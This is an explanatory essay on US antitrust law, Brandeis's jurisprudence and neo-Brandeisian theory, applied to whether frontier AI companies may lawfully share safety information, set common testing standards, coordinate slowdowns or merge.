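# Neo-Brandeisian antitrust and safety coordination among frontier AI companies

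## What is neo-Brandeisian antitrust, and what counts as a safety agreement?

Neo-Brandeisian antitrust is a school of thought in US competition law. Its members want the law to disperse private economic power and protect the competitive process, and they consider low consumer prices too narrow a measure of a healthy market. It is named after Louis Brandeis, a critic of big business who sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. Supporters also call it the antimonopoly movement, and detractors have called it "hipster antitrust". The news site Semafor recalled in 2026 that thinkers in both parties took it up in the 2010s. It reached government in 2021, when President Biden made Lina Khan chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), put Jonathan Kanter in charge of the Antitrust Division at the Department of Justice (DOJ) and brought Tim Wu into the White House.

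Frontier AI companies, or labs, train AI models at or near the most capable level. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists dangers that such models may bring, including help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and a loss of human oversight. Felstead, a legal researcher, fears that competition leads each lab to skimp on precautions. A safety agreement is any agreement between rival AI companies whose stated aim is to reduce danger from AI. Such an agreement might relieve the competitive pressure, but antitrust enforcers are suspicious of agreements between rivals, and in 2026 some of the leading labs sought legal permission to slow down together.

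### The statutes

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890 outlaws any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The offence requires an agreement, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model does not violate section 1, but two labs that promise each other to delay might. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for a person. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing, according to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws.

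Section 2 deals with monopoly. A single firm can violate it, but not by size alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* (Marar, 2024) explains that a company may win a monopoly through a better product or luck, but may not build or protect one by shutting rivals out. In 2001 a federal appeals court held Microsoft liable for practices that kept competitors from challenging its hold on PC operating systems. Section 2 also covers companies that conspire to monopolize, so rivals who jointly lock others out of a market can face claims under both sections.

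Mergers fall under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914. A purchase is unlawful if its effect may be "substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" lets a court stop a deal before any harm has occurred. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024), the ban covers buying any part of another company's shares, so a minority investment can also violate it. Federal enforcers have lately brought more cases under section 7 than under any other antitrust provision, according to *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025), an article in the Texas Law Review.

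Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, also from 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition". It covers everything that violates the Sherman Act, plus harmful practices that fit none of that act's categories. Only the FTC can enforce it. Marar notes that the remedy is an order to stop the practice, without the Sherman Act's criminal penalties.

A reassuring letter from federal enforcers would not settle a lab's legal position. Private parties harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses, and most states have their own antitrust laws.

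### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

Read literally, section 1 would forbid ordinary business such as forming a partnership, since partners restrain trade between themselves. The Supreme Court decided long ago that the statute forbids only unreasonable restraints, and courts have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers or territories are illegal, whatever their effects or justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The choice of rule often matters more than any later step in the case, because a company can justify its agreement only under the rule of reason. Marar reports that judges have moved many practices out of the per se category in recent decades and hesitate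 to use it where the circumstances are complex.

Safety is hard to weigh under the rule of reason. A lab can present it as a form of product quality, which competition is supposed to improve. But much of the danger from advanced AI would fall on people who never bought the product, and protecting them is not, on its face, a benefit to competition.

### Consumer welfare and its critics

The statutes leave "competition" undefined. Through the 1960s, judges focused on market structure. They blocked mergers that would leave a market to a few large firms, because they expected such firms to collude easily and keep newcomers out. Economists and lawyers of the Chicago School rejected this view. Robert Bork, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, argued in 1966, and again in his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to serve consumer welfare alone. In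 1979 the Supreme Court adopted Bork's phrase and called the act a "consumer welfare prescription". In 1982 the Reagan administration rewrote the government's merger guidelines around the danger that merged firms would hold prices above the competitive level.

The resulting consumer welfare standard is the prevailing US test. Under it, a court or enforcer asks whether conduct harms buyers through higher prices, lower output, lower quality or less innovation. Bork's own version was looser. According to the OECD's *The Consumer Welfare Standard* (2023), he seems to have counted gains to producers too, so a merger could raise prices and still pass if it saved the companies enough money. The leading antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2021) criticises both Bork and the neo-Brandeisians for caring too little about high output and low prices.

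Defenders value the standard largely because it constrains judges. Ginsburg (2023), a federal appeals judge, calls its acceptance "a hard-won victory". Ginsburg had complained in an earlier article that judges used to choose freely among conflicting values that no one could measure against each other.

Khan (2017), in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, used Amazon to criticize the consumer welfare standard. Amazon had sold goods below cost for years while investors kept backing it, and had come to run the marketplace, delivery network and cloud servers on which many of its competitors depended. Customers loved the low prices, and enforcers saw little to object to. Khan argued that enforcers who wait for prices to rise act only after a firm has gained the power to raise them, when competition is much harder to restore. She would have them look earlier, at barriers to entry, conflicts of interest,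 control of data and bottlenecks, and bargaining power.

The other half of Khan's case is political. Senator John Sherman, defending his antitrust bill in 1890, said that a people who would not endure a king should not endure "an autocrat of trade". Khan uses such speeches to identify two ways private power threatens self-government. A few people can turn great wealth into influence over the state. They can also govern everyone else's welfare directly, through decisions made inside their companies. Wu, a law professor at Columbia, gave a similar warning in the book *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), which takes its title from Brandeis and connects industrial concentration with the rise of fascism in interwar Germany.

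Wu also proposed a replacement test that year, in an essay for Competition Policy International's *Hipster Antitrust* (2018). The court would ask whether the conduct is merely part of the competitive process or is meant to "suppress or even destroy competition", wording that Wu took from a 1918 opinion by Brandeis. Wu compares the judge to a football referee. A referee can call fouls, but no one could referee a match under orders to maximise "fan welfare". To apply the test, an enforcer would work through five questions:

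- Who is complaining, an established firm or a challenger?
- Who is the accused, and does it have enough market power to affect competition?
- Is the conduct a better or cheaper product, or a foul such as sabotage or the manipulation of a standards process?
- Is there evidence that the conduct suppressed or distorted competition?
- Does it touch non-economic values, above all political ones, for instance by preserving an oligopoly with political influence?

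Most of these questions presuppose an aggressor and a victim. They are awkward to apply to a safety agreement that every large lab signs willingly, where any losers would be customers and smaller developers outside the agreement.

Critics usually reply that such goals are vague and give enforcers too much discretion. Elyse Dorsey, Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright, writing in the same collection as Wu, predict that corporations would use the looser law to hinder their competitors, so a movement against corporate influence would increase it. Daniel Crane, also in that collection, asks what principle would settle a conflict between consumers and the other interests the school wants to protect. Melamed and Petit argue in *Before "After Consumer Welfare"* (2018) that Wu misunderstands how antitrust already works under the consumer welfare standard.

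Wu replies that welfare is itself too abstract to measure, and that decades of economic testimony have produced arguments rather than the answers Bork promised. Kanter (2023), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Competition Welfare Standards*, adds that five antitrust experts will often give six definitions of the standard. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that both tests are uncertain. Wu's critics have their strongest case against his last question, since two honest judges could easily disagree about when an oligopoly has too much political influence. Their case against his other questions is weaker, because courts already ask about market power and exclusion. The OECD also finds it debatable how far the two standards differ in practice, apart from the attention Wu's approach gives to workers and suppliers.

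### Protecting competition is different from weighing the public interest

Some countries let officials approve an otherwise unlawful merger or agreement for the good of society, as one might expect a law with political purposes to do. Andreas Mundt, head of the German cartel office, told Competition Policy International in 2018 that the economics ministry can clear a merger his office has prohibited if advantages to the whole economy or an overriding public interest outweigh the loss of competition. Past reasons have included jobs, health research and energy security. In Australia, the competition authority can authorise an otherwise unlawful agreement if the benefits to the public exceed the detriment. In March 2023 it let a group of electricity buyers pool their demand for renewable power, and it counted lower greenhouse gas emissions among the benefits. It could count reduced danger from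 AI as a public benefit in the same way.

Neo-Brandeisian antitrust does not have to allow this, and Kanter expressly refused it while running the Antitrust Division. In Kanter's view, enforcers should keep markets competitive and let the benefits follow, rather than choose which values to promote at the expense of others. Kanter relied on the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Philadelphia National Bank*, which held that an anticompetitive merger is illegal even if it would be beneficial on some "ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits." The Court reasoned that Congress had banned such mergers, "the benign and the malignant alike," and had accepted that the ban might have drawbacks.

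Others in the school are less strict. Wu reports that some members think balancing several values is a judge's job. But even under Wu's own test, political concerns are a reason to be suspicious of entrenched firms, and an accused company can justify its conduct only by arguing that it helps competition. Someone can therefore believe that antitrust exists partly to protect democracy and still refuse to consider the argument that a particular cartel would be good for humanity.

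### Four kinds of safety arrangement

"Safety cooperation" covers activities that have little in common legally. Four matter most, and the first three come from Felstead's list of ways labs can work together.

*Sharing safety information.* Labs can tell each other about accidents and near misses, ways to measure dangerous abilities, and methods of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Little of this needs to affect what a lab sells or when. The legal risk is that labs may also reveal release dates or research plans, which rivals can use to coordinate without a formal agreement.

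Under *a common testing standard*, the labs agree on how to test models for danger, and perhaps on what result a model must achieve before release. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025 that focused on models already available to the public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. A shared testing method does little to restrain companies, but a shared pass mark is more serious because the companies that write it can make it too expensive for others to meet. Wu includes the manipulation of standards in his list of fouls.

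In a *coordinated slowdown*, rivals limit the pace of training or release. In the version Felstead discusses, a lab whose model crosses a danger threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them stop developing models of that type until they have adequate safeguards. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available. It also carries the most legal risk, because competitors who agree to produce less are doing what cartels do to raise prices. If a court saw the pause as a plain restriction of output, it could apply the per se rule and not consider the safety argument at all.

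In a *merger of labs*, one company buys another, or two combine, on the ground that a single careful developer is safer than two in a race. Section 7 would govern the deal. OpenAI's charter makes a similar promise that stops short of a merger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" nears artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The industry uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the other lab would presumably require that lab's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement under section 1.

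Neo-Brandeisians have reasons both to support and to oppose such arrangements. They have long argued that price is a poor measure of the harm a badly run market can do, and a catastrophe that buyers don't foresee would be an extreme example. But they also distrust powerful firms that act together. Labs that could jointly decide how fast AI develops, and on what conditions others may build it, would hold the kind of private power over public life that Khan and Wu want the law to break up. The question is whether neo-Brandeisian principles allow any of these four arrangements, and on what terms.

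## Did Brandeis accept cooperation among competitors?

Brandeis encouraged cooperation among small firms and opposed it among large ones. In a letter of November 1911, which Winerman quotes in a history of the FTC's origins, he wrote that the government should encourage "not combination, but co-operation". A combination, such as the steel or oil trust, put former competitors under single control. Cooperating firms kept their own owners and customers but shared information or agreed on how to trade. The distinction looks helpful to the labs, since a safety agreement would also leave each one independent, but Brandeis distrusted some of what businessmen called cooperation.

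### The case against bigness

Brandeis thought that very large companies were usually inefficient as well as dangerous. In *Trusts and Efficiency*, a 1912 article for Collier's Weekly, he argued that every line of business has a "unit of greatest efficiency", beyond which the disadvantages of size outweigh the advantages, partly because one manager can supervise only so much. He also argued that no American industry needed a monopoly to reach that size.

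Brandeis drew his main evidence from government investigations of the trusts. In 1901 the bankers who formed the United States Steel Corporation bought out Andrew Carnegie, who could make steel for several dollars a ton less than anyone else. They paid with securities worth $447 million, though a federal commissioner's generous valuation put his company's tangible assets at under $198 million. Brandeis called the difference a bribe to remove an efficient competitor. By 1910 the new corporation's share of American steel ingots and castings had fallen from 65.7 to 54.3 percent. The tobacco trust earned 4 percent on its assets in cigars, where it held about an eighth of the trade, and 103.5 percent in its smoking tobacco subsidiaries, where it held three-quarters. Brandeis attributed the difference to control of the market, because the same managers ran both businesses.

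ITIF (2022), a technology think tank that opposes the neo-Brandeisians, quotes the historian Thomas McCraw's judgement that Brandeis believed a business "could become big only through illegitimate means". Much of Brandeis's rhetoric fits that description, but his proposals were milder. The Collier's Weekly article defends bills that would have let a business grow as large as it could by its own efforts. The bills targeted companies that had grown by absorbing competitors, and would have presumed such a combination unreasonable if it controlled more than 30 percent of the country's business.

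Brandeis's political objection was that combination created dependence. J. P. Morgan & Co., the leading investment bank of the time, had told a congressional committee that the country's "great transactions" required large banks to cooperate. In *A Curse of Bigness*, Brandeis (1913) called cooperation a euphemism and examined what the transactions had paid for. The Union Pacific railroad had issued about $375 million of securities in fourteen years. It paid for nearly all its new track and equipment out of earnings, and spent most of the money it raised on shares in other railroads. The bankers were therefore defending their concentration by citing a need that earlier combinations had created. Meanwhile, towns and investors that had once controlled their own railroads had become "subjects or satellites of the Money Trust". Brandeis concluded that anyone who wants to combine companies should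 have to justify it, because every combination concentrates power.

Brandeis would have asked a similar question of labs that seek to act together because racing is dangerous. Since the labs are the ones racing, he would have wanted to know how much of the danger each could remove alone.

### Resale prices and the small producer (1913)

Brandeis defended some restraints, including price contracts between a manufacturer and the independent shops that sold its goods. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Dr. Miles* case that a medicine maker could not bind retailers to a minimum price. Manufacturers of branded goods organised against the ruling through the American Fair Trade League. Jotwell, a journal of legal book reviews, credits Brandeis with naming the practice they wanted to protect "fair trade".

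Brandeis defended letting manufacturers set retail prices in *Competition That Kills*, an essay in Harper's Weekly (1913). One of his examples was the Ingersoll watch, which the maker advertised everywhere at one dollar. A shop that sold it for 67 cents lost money on the watch but misled customers into thinking its other goods were just as cheap. Regular dealers could not match the price and stopped selling the watch. The discount shop soon moved on to another bargain, and the maker was left without outlets.

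Brandeis then compared this maker with Standard Oil, which sold from its own tank wagons and so controlled its retail prices without a contract. A small manufacturer had to sell through independent shops, so a ban on price contracts restricted it but not the monopoly. Brandeis expected small manufacturers to respond by merging or joining chains of stores, and he called the displacement of independent businessmen by huge corporations "a grave danger to our democracy".

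The essay also distinguishes an independent maker from a trust. A maker who charges too much loses customers to other brands, so buyers pay the price voluntarily. Buyers have no such choice when a trust fixes the price of a staple. Brandeis asked whether courts should forbid "voluntary regulation of competition by those engaged in business", but the businesses he had in mind faced competitors outside the arrangement. His example is also a vertical agreement, between a producer and its dealers, so it gives only indirect support to agreements between rivals. US law moved some way towards his view in 2007, when the Supreme Court stopped treating minimum resale prices as automatically illegal and began judging them under the rule of reason.

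### The grain exchange (1918)

Two years after joining the U.S. Supreme Court, Brandeis wrote its opinion in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), a case about an agreement between direct competitors. The Board ran the world's leading grain market and had about 1,600 members. Its regular session ended in the early afternoon and was followed by a short session, the "Call," for grain still on its way to Chicago. Under a 1906 rule, members who wanted to buy such grain after the Call had to offer the Call's closing price until trading resumed at 9:30 the next morning.

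The government argued that the rule was illegal simply because men in a strong position had agreed on a price. The Court rejected this argument without dissent. Brandeis wrote that every agreement about trade restrains someone, so a court must ask whether a restraint "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or may suppress it. The court should consider the business before and after the restraint, the harm the parties wanted to cure, their reason for choosing this remedy, and the restraint's actual or probable effects.

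Brandeis found the rule narrow. It covered one type of grain for part of the day, and farmers and country dealers could still sell in other cities. It had no appreciable effect on general market prices and did not materially change the amount of grain reaching Chicago. It also replaced private bids with a public market and spread the business among far more Chicago merchants. The Board said it had adopted the rule partly to break a monopoly held by four or five warehouse owners. The trial judge struck that claim from the record, so no court tested it, although the wider spread of business is consistent with it.

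Labs would welcome Brandeis's test in this opinion because it would let a court hear evidence about the danger that a safety agreement was meant to prevent, which the per se rule would exclude. But Brandeis added that good intentions do not save an otherwise objectionable restraint and only help a judge understand the facts and predict the consequences.

### The hardwood mills (1921)

Brandeis gave his fullest defence of cooperation between competitors in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Column Co. v. United States* (1921). The case concerned 365 hardwood producers in eighteen states who belonged to what their trade association called the Open Competition Plan. Each member reported every sale to a central office, with the price and the buyer's name, as well as its shipments, monthly production, stocks and price lists. The office could audit these reports. It sent members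 regular digests, and a "Manager of Statistics" added comments on the market. Members met 49 times in about a year.

The Court ruled six to three that the Plan's members had formed an illegal conspiracy. No one had proved an explicit agreement on prices or output, but the majority thought the Plan had the same effect, and observed that real competitors do not open their books to one another. Members received questionnaires about how much they expected to produce over the next two months, and a report headed "Stop, Look and Listen" with a warning against overproduction. At a meeting in January 1919, the chairman said that "no man is safe in increasing his production".

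Brandeis saw scattered mills trying to learn what the large buyers already knew. More than 9,000 hardwood mills operated in the eastern United States, many far from any city. The government collected and published figures on grain, cotton, coal and oil, but not on hardwood. Large companies could afford their own statisticians. The Plan gave small producers similar information, and each remained free to set its own prices and output. Brandeis pointed out that members' prices differed, that they were buying new machinery on an unprecedented scale, and that some ran their mills at night. The warnings about overproduction had only urged self-restraint, which he thought Congress had never meant to prohibit, and the mills seemed to have ignored them.

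Brandeis thought the offence was coercion and the effect on prices was irrelevant. In his view, advice from someone powerful enough can amount to a command, and a firm can have such power merely because of its position. He held that firms that reach or seek dominance by combining break the law "however good the motives or the manners of those participating", provided that the restraint is unreasonable. He found no dominance among the hardwood producers, whom he called "a multitude of small rivals".

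Brandeis ended by warning that if the Court forbade small firms to cooperate, they might merge into a trust that could dominate its workers, its customers and much of the community. The Court had recently allowed one corporation to control half the steel industry and another to control almost all the shoe machinery business.

### Did this cooperation simply raise prices?

Critics have good evidence that the Plan raised prices. During 1919 the prices of different kinds of oak rose by 33 to 296 percent. One member told the association that its first report had let him charge $6 more per thousand feet for a special item. Another wrote that everyone with access to the reports brought their prices "to the top". The members were also larger than Brandeis implied. They admitted that they ran 5 percent of the mills and produced a third of the lumber, so an average member mill produced roughly nine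 times as much as an average mill outside the Plan.

The historian Laura Phillips Sawyer has found similar behaviour well beyond lumber. *The Economics and Ideology of American Fair Trade* describes an experiment in "managed competition" that let trade associations determine prices and allocate markets. Her book *American Fair Trade* (2017) argues that associations of independent proprietors lobbied and went to court to reshape competition policy for their own benefit, which suggests that small firms can want a cartel as much as large ones do.

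In his dissent, Brandeis replied partly by pointing to other causes of the higher prices. Heavy rain had made it hard to get logs out of the forests, and even the majority accepted that prices were rising generally that year. High prices were also encouraging the mills to produce more, which is hard to reconcile with a successful scheme to restrict output. This is a reasonable answer to the price figures, but it does not address the members' own letters. The minutes quoted by the majority also make it difficult to accept Brandeis's statement that there was no evidence of any purpose to curtail production.

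Brandeis also replied that Congress had not outlawed every arrangement that leads to higher prices. He conceded that the Plan might have raised prices on average, but thought this acceptable in exchange for a market in which small producers could survive. People who want to disperse economic power may accept that tradeoff, but those who judge antitrust by consumer welfare will reject it.

The political scientist Gerald Berk defends Brandeis as having found a third way between breaking up large companies and supervising monopolies, according to Mehrotra's (2011) review of Berk's *Louis D. Brandeis and the Making of Regulated Competition*. Under this "regulated competition", the FTC would help businesses compare costs and learn better methods, so that they competed by improving and not by cutting wages or quality. The young agency held conferences at which the firms in a trade compared practices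 and agreed on standards. *The Politics of Accountability* (Berk 2009) describes how the Justice Department and private litigants challenged these conferences in court in the 1920s. According to Mehrotra, Berk concludes that the courts restricted the experiment but did not end it, and that parts of it lasted for decades in some industries. Competitors can therefore cooperate on methods without setting a common price, but this seems safer when a public agency runs the meetings than when the sellers hire their own expert to interpret the market.

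### What Congress allowed workers and farmers to do

While Brandeis was developing these ideas, Congress wrote two exceptions into antitrust law. Section 6 of the Clayton Act of 1914 states that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of ..." and protects the lawful activities of unions and of farm organisations formed for mutual help, as long as they have no capital stock and do not operate for profit. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 went further for farmers by allowing them to process and sell their crops together, even through an association that issues stock. The association must work for its members' mutual benefit, handle no more produce from outsiders than from members, and either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8 percent a year. If it uses its power to raise prices unduly, the Secretary of Agriculture can order it to stop.

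Both laws help people who have little bargaining power alone and face a much larger employer or buyer. They also keep outside investors from taking over the privilege. Magnuson (2026) argues that such thinking was once common, and that politicians often said capitalism needed a balance between competition and cooperation. Today's neo-Brandeisians still make a similar case for joint action by workers and small firms.

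One labour case resembles the AI debate quite closely. In *Duplex Printing Press Co. v. Deering* (1921), the Supreme Court read section 6 narrowly and ruled against a machinists' union that had organised a boycott of a printing press maker. Brandeis, dissenting, noted that only four companies made such presses and that three had granted the union's terms, including an eight-hour day. Two of those three had told the union that they would have to withdraw the terms unless the fourth company granted them too. AI labs make a similar argument about safety, saying that no lab can keep costly standards for long if a competitor refuses them. But Brandeis was defending joint action by the workers, and he did not suggest that the manufacturers should settle the matter by an agreement among themselves.

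### A pact among AI companies

Brandeis never listed conditions for lawful cooperation. Four features recur in his arguments, although no single case had all of them. The cooperating firms were numerous and mostly small, or at least he believed they were. They shared their information with the public, and each could ignore the group's advice. They were also trying to survive against a larger rival or buyer.

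If the few most valuable AI companies agreed to stop training models above a certain level of ability, they would clearly be too large a group for Brandeis to accept. They would control most of the industry's frontier, and even a suggestion from them could work as a command to companies that buy from them or depend on their models. Brandeis condemned this kind of dominance through combination in 1921, whatever the motives behind it. He also warned that small firms would merge into giants if the law barred them from cooperating, but that would not justify the pact because these companies are already giants.

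The pact would also fail on freedom to deviate, at least if it was meant to be effective. The hardwood producers were free to run their mills all night despite a warning against overproduction. Labs could likewise issue a joint appeal for restraint that each was free to disregard, and they could make a respectable argument from Brandeis's dissent that this would be lawful. But the appeal would do little to slow a race, because every lab would still fear that another was carrying on. The features that would make a slowdown effective, such as firm promises and penalties, would also take it outside his defence.

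The grain case is a better precedent for the labs, since the Board's rule did bind its members. But a slowdown is meant to reduce what the members produce, whereas the Call rule left traders free to buy elsewhere and hardly affected the amount of grain that reached Chicago. This difference applies even to a short pause on one type of model, which might otherwise resemble a rule about trading hours.

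The leading labs would also not be defending themselves against a larger rival. A group of small developers that pooled their testing to keep up with those labs would be much closer to the hardwood mills. The leading labs could publish every term of their pact, but openness would not cure the other failures. Brandeis also opposed such arrangements when the state approved of them. Kirat and Marty recount his opposition to the New Deal industry codes of the 1930s, which bound every firm in a trade and were immune from antitrust. *Information Exchange among Firms* (2020) finds him consistent on this from 1912 to 1935, because he always wanted economic power dispersed and never trusted an alliance of big business with big government.

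Brandeis would very probably have accepted labs publishing their safety data. If labs released their accident reports, test results and methods of measuring dangerous abilities, customers and small developers could use them as easily as the labs could. Each lab would still decide what to build and when. The small number of contributors would matter less because the information would help outsiders compete, which was Brandeis's main reason for defending the hardwood reports.

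Such an exchange could probably satisfy the 1921 majority as well. The majority objected that the reports went only to sellers, that they covered future production, and that a hired expert used them to recommend a common course. In 1925 the Court approved a plan without those features. According to LexPlug's summary of *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States*, the flooring makers published their statistics in trade journals and remained free to sell at any price. There were only 22 of them, and they made about 70 percent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring, so even a concentrated industry may share information this way. Labs would need to leave out release dates and plans for future training, which are the closest equivalents of the future production covered in the hardwood questionnaires.

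Some safety findings are too dangerous to publish. A lab that discovers a way around a competitor's safeguards may want to tell only that competitor, because attackers could use the same method. Such a private exchange lacks the openness Brandeis relied on. The hardwood association sent copies of its reports to the Justice Department and the FTC, and labs could do the same with confidential findings. Officials could then check for hidden coordination, although small developers and the public would still not see the findings.

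## When do today's neo-Brandeisians let rivals act together?

Legal scholars in today's antimonopoly movement have built a general theory around Brandeis's preference for cooperation among small businesses, which he defended one case at a time. They argue that antitrust law already lets some people plan economic activity together and forbids others to do so, and that lawmakers should choose openly who gets permission.

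### Coordination rights

*Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (Paul, 2020) points out that three separate firms break the law if they agree on a price, but if they become divisions of one company, its managers can set a single price for all three. Customers may pay the same either way, but courts treat a company and its divisions as one actor, so they find no agreement for section 1 of the Sherman Act to forbid. Paul, a law professor, calls this the firm exemption, and uses "coordination rights" to mean legal permission to plan economic activity jointly, inside a firm or between firms.

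Paul's next premise is that nothing outside antitrust law requires the exemption. Property, contract and corporate law allow people to form companies, but they don't explain why a company's internal price setting should escape a law against fixing prices. Bork's explanation was that firms can cut costs by organising production under one management and cartels can't. Paul replies that even if firms usually do better, the law rarely makes the second-best arrangement a crime. The evidence on economies of scale is also disputed, and the case for them is weakest in services, where people work alone with their own tools. Some benefits of cooperation might appear only after the law allows it. For example, truck drivers who could bargain together might earn enough to invest in cleaner vehicles.

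Paul then argues that the law consistently favors control over cooperation. Uber sets fares for hundreds of thousands of drivers while maintaining that they are independent businesses, but drivers who agreed on fares among themselves would risk a price-fixing case. When Seattle passed an ordinance to let drivers bargain jointly, the Justice Department and the FTC filed a brief arguing that federal antitrust law overrode it.

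If these premises hold, refusing coordination rights to drivers is a policy choice that needs as much justification as granting them to Uber. Paul concludes that these rights belong to the public, which should allocate them for the public good. This part of the theory doesn't yet exclude AI companies, so a group of labs could accept it and apply for coordination rights on the ground that slower development is in the public interest.

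The movement's second commitment, to dispersing power, is the obstacle for the labs. In *Privileging Consolidation and Proscribing Cooperation*, Vaheesan (2020), of the antimonopoly group Open Markets Institute, wants tight limits on mergers by medium-sized and large companies, and freedom for workers, professionals and small firms to act together against stronger parties. He thinks enforcers have had these priorities backwards. In 2016 the Justice Department filed 39 criminal cartel complaints, challenged or modified 15 mergers, and sued no monopolists. That year it also sued AT&T and DirecTV for improperly sharing information during negotiations with a Los Angeles sports channel. It had let AT&T buy DirecTV the year before, so by then the two companies could lawfully make such negotiating decisions together.

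### Who would gain these rights, and who would not

The theory most clearly helps gig workers, because many earn little and cannot negotiate with the platform on their own. It also covers self-employed professionals. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that higher pay had improved the defence of poor clients, but it held the boycott illegal per se. The FTC later brought cases against associations of music teachers, ice skating coaches and church organists.

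*Finding Common Ground Among Antitrust Reformers* lists small businesses, farmers and workers as suppliers whose collective action the movement endorses when they deal with large firms. Vaheesan gives the example of merchants on Amazon's marketplace, who could seek lower commissions if they were free to bargain as a group. News publishers have also asked to bargain jointly. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let them negotiate as a group with Google and Facebook over payment for their articles. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2022, but Congress did not pass it. Publishers are a less certain case than drivers, since a newspaper chain may itself be a dominant employer and advertising seller in its own towns.

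None of this gives dominant firms a right to coordinate with one another. Paul acknowledges that powerful companies also fix prices, and are more likely to do so in markets with few sellers. But they can instead merge or control smaller businesses by contract, whereas small producers who want to stay independent can only cooperate.

Paul suggests several ways to widen coordination rights, which would affect labs differently. Congress could exempt firms below a certain level of assets and revenue, along the lines of the farm cooperative law of 1922. That would help small AI developers but not Google. Courts could also accept more justifications for cooperation, including the prevention of destructive competition. Paul takes this idea from *Appalachian Coals*, a 1933 case in which the Supreme Court let coal producers sell through a joint agency when prices were unsustainably low. The leading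 labs could use such a rule, because they too say competition is driving everyone towards conduct that none of them would choose on their own.

Paul's most radical proposal is to treat cartels and firms alike. Courts would condemn an agreement only if they would also break up, or refuse to permit, a single company with the same size and market share. Under this rule, a slowdown pact among the leading labs would be about as suspect as a merger of those labs, so anyone who shares Vaheesan's view of mergers would have to oppose the pact. Paul also requires horizontal cooperation to have an "appropriate public oversight mechanism", but does not describe how it would work.

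### What the Khan FTC did for gig workers

The agencies moved towards this view while Khan chaired the FTC. In September 2022 the FTC announced that it would pursue gig companies that deceived workers about pay, imposed unfair contract terms, or coordinated to fix wages. The announcement left open whether the workers themselves could coordinate.

In January 2025 the FTC issued its *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity*. The commission maintained that workers may organise and bargain over their pay and conditions even if a company classifies them as independent contractors. It relied mainly on the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which defines a labour dispute as covering people whether or not they are employer and employee. It also cited a Supreme Court case in which members of the New Negro Alliance had picketed a grocery store to make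 it hire Black workers. The Court found a labour dispute even though the picketers were not the store's employees.

The statement covered only how the FTC itself would enforce the law, so private companies and other agencies could still sue drivers. The FTC also conceded that courts had not yet decided whether the exemption covered gig workers. The statement concerned only people's labour and working conditions, so it did not support companies that want to coordinate their products.

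Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected, partly because they thought the outgoing commission should not announce policy changes six days before Trump's inauguration (Ferguson 2025, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). *Parting Shots*, a commentary for the Federalist Society, also objected to the substance, arguing that the FTC was contradicting about a hundred years of case law. The wording of the 1932 act favours the FTC's reading, but contractors who relied on that reading would have been taking a real risk in court.

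### Information exchange and the Collaboration Guidelines

The same agencies became less tolerant of cooperation among businesses in general. In 2023 they withdrew their safe harbours for exchanging information, which were published conditions under which they would not normally sue. The best known, from 1990s policy statements on health care, required a third party to run the exchange, the data to be more than three months old, and at least five providers to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. Many companies and trade associations had designed their data sharing around the safe harbours, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

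Frontier labs would have had trouble meeting some of these conditions, because there are few such labs and a warning about a dangerous model loses much of its value after three months. Small firms lost the safe harbours too, which fits poorly with Brandeis's defence of the hardwood producers. The withdrawal therefore reflects the movement's suspicion of large firms more than its sympathy for small ones.

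Companies could still find broader advice in the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the two agencies had issued in April 2000. The guidelines kept the per se rule for agreements that almost always raise prices or reduce output. But the agencies would apply the rule of reason, as they did to most other collaborations, if such an agreement was reasonably necessary to a genuine pooling of resources, such as a joint research centre.

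The guidelines also had two safe harbours of their own. The first protected collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The second protected joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do comparable work. Labs could have relied on the second for a shared project on, say, detecting deception by AI models, if enough capable teams remained outside the project. Neither safe harbour covered agreements that were illegal per se, so a coordinated slowdown would have had no protection if a court put it in that category.

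On December 11, 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. The FTC vote was 3–2 along party lines. According to Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, the agencies acted partly because courts had since decided important cases about collaborations and because the guidelines relied on other policies that were outdated or no longer in force. Commissioner Bedoya listed the cases in a separate statement, including a 2024 appeals court decision against American Airlines. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported that the agencies also said the guidelines did not address artificial intelligence and algorithmic pricing and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes".

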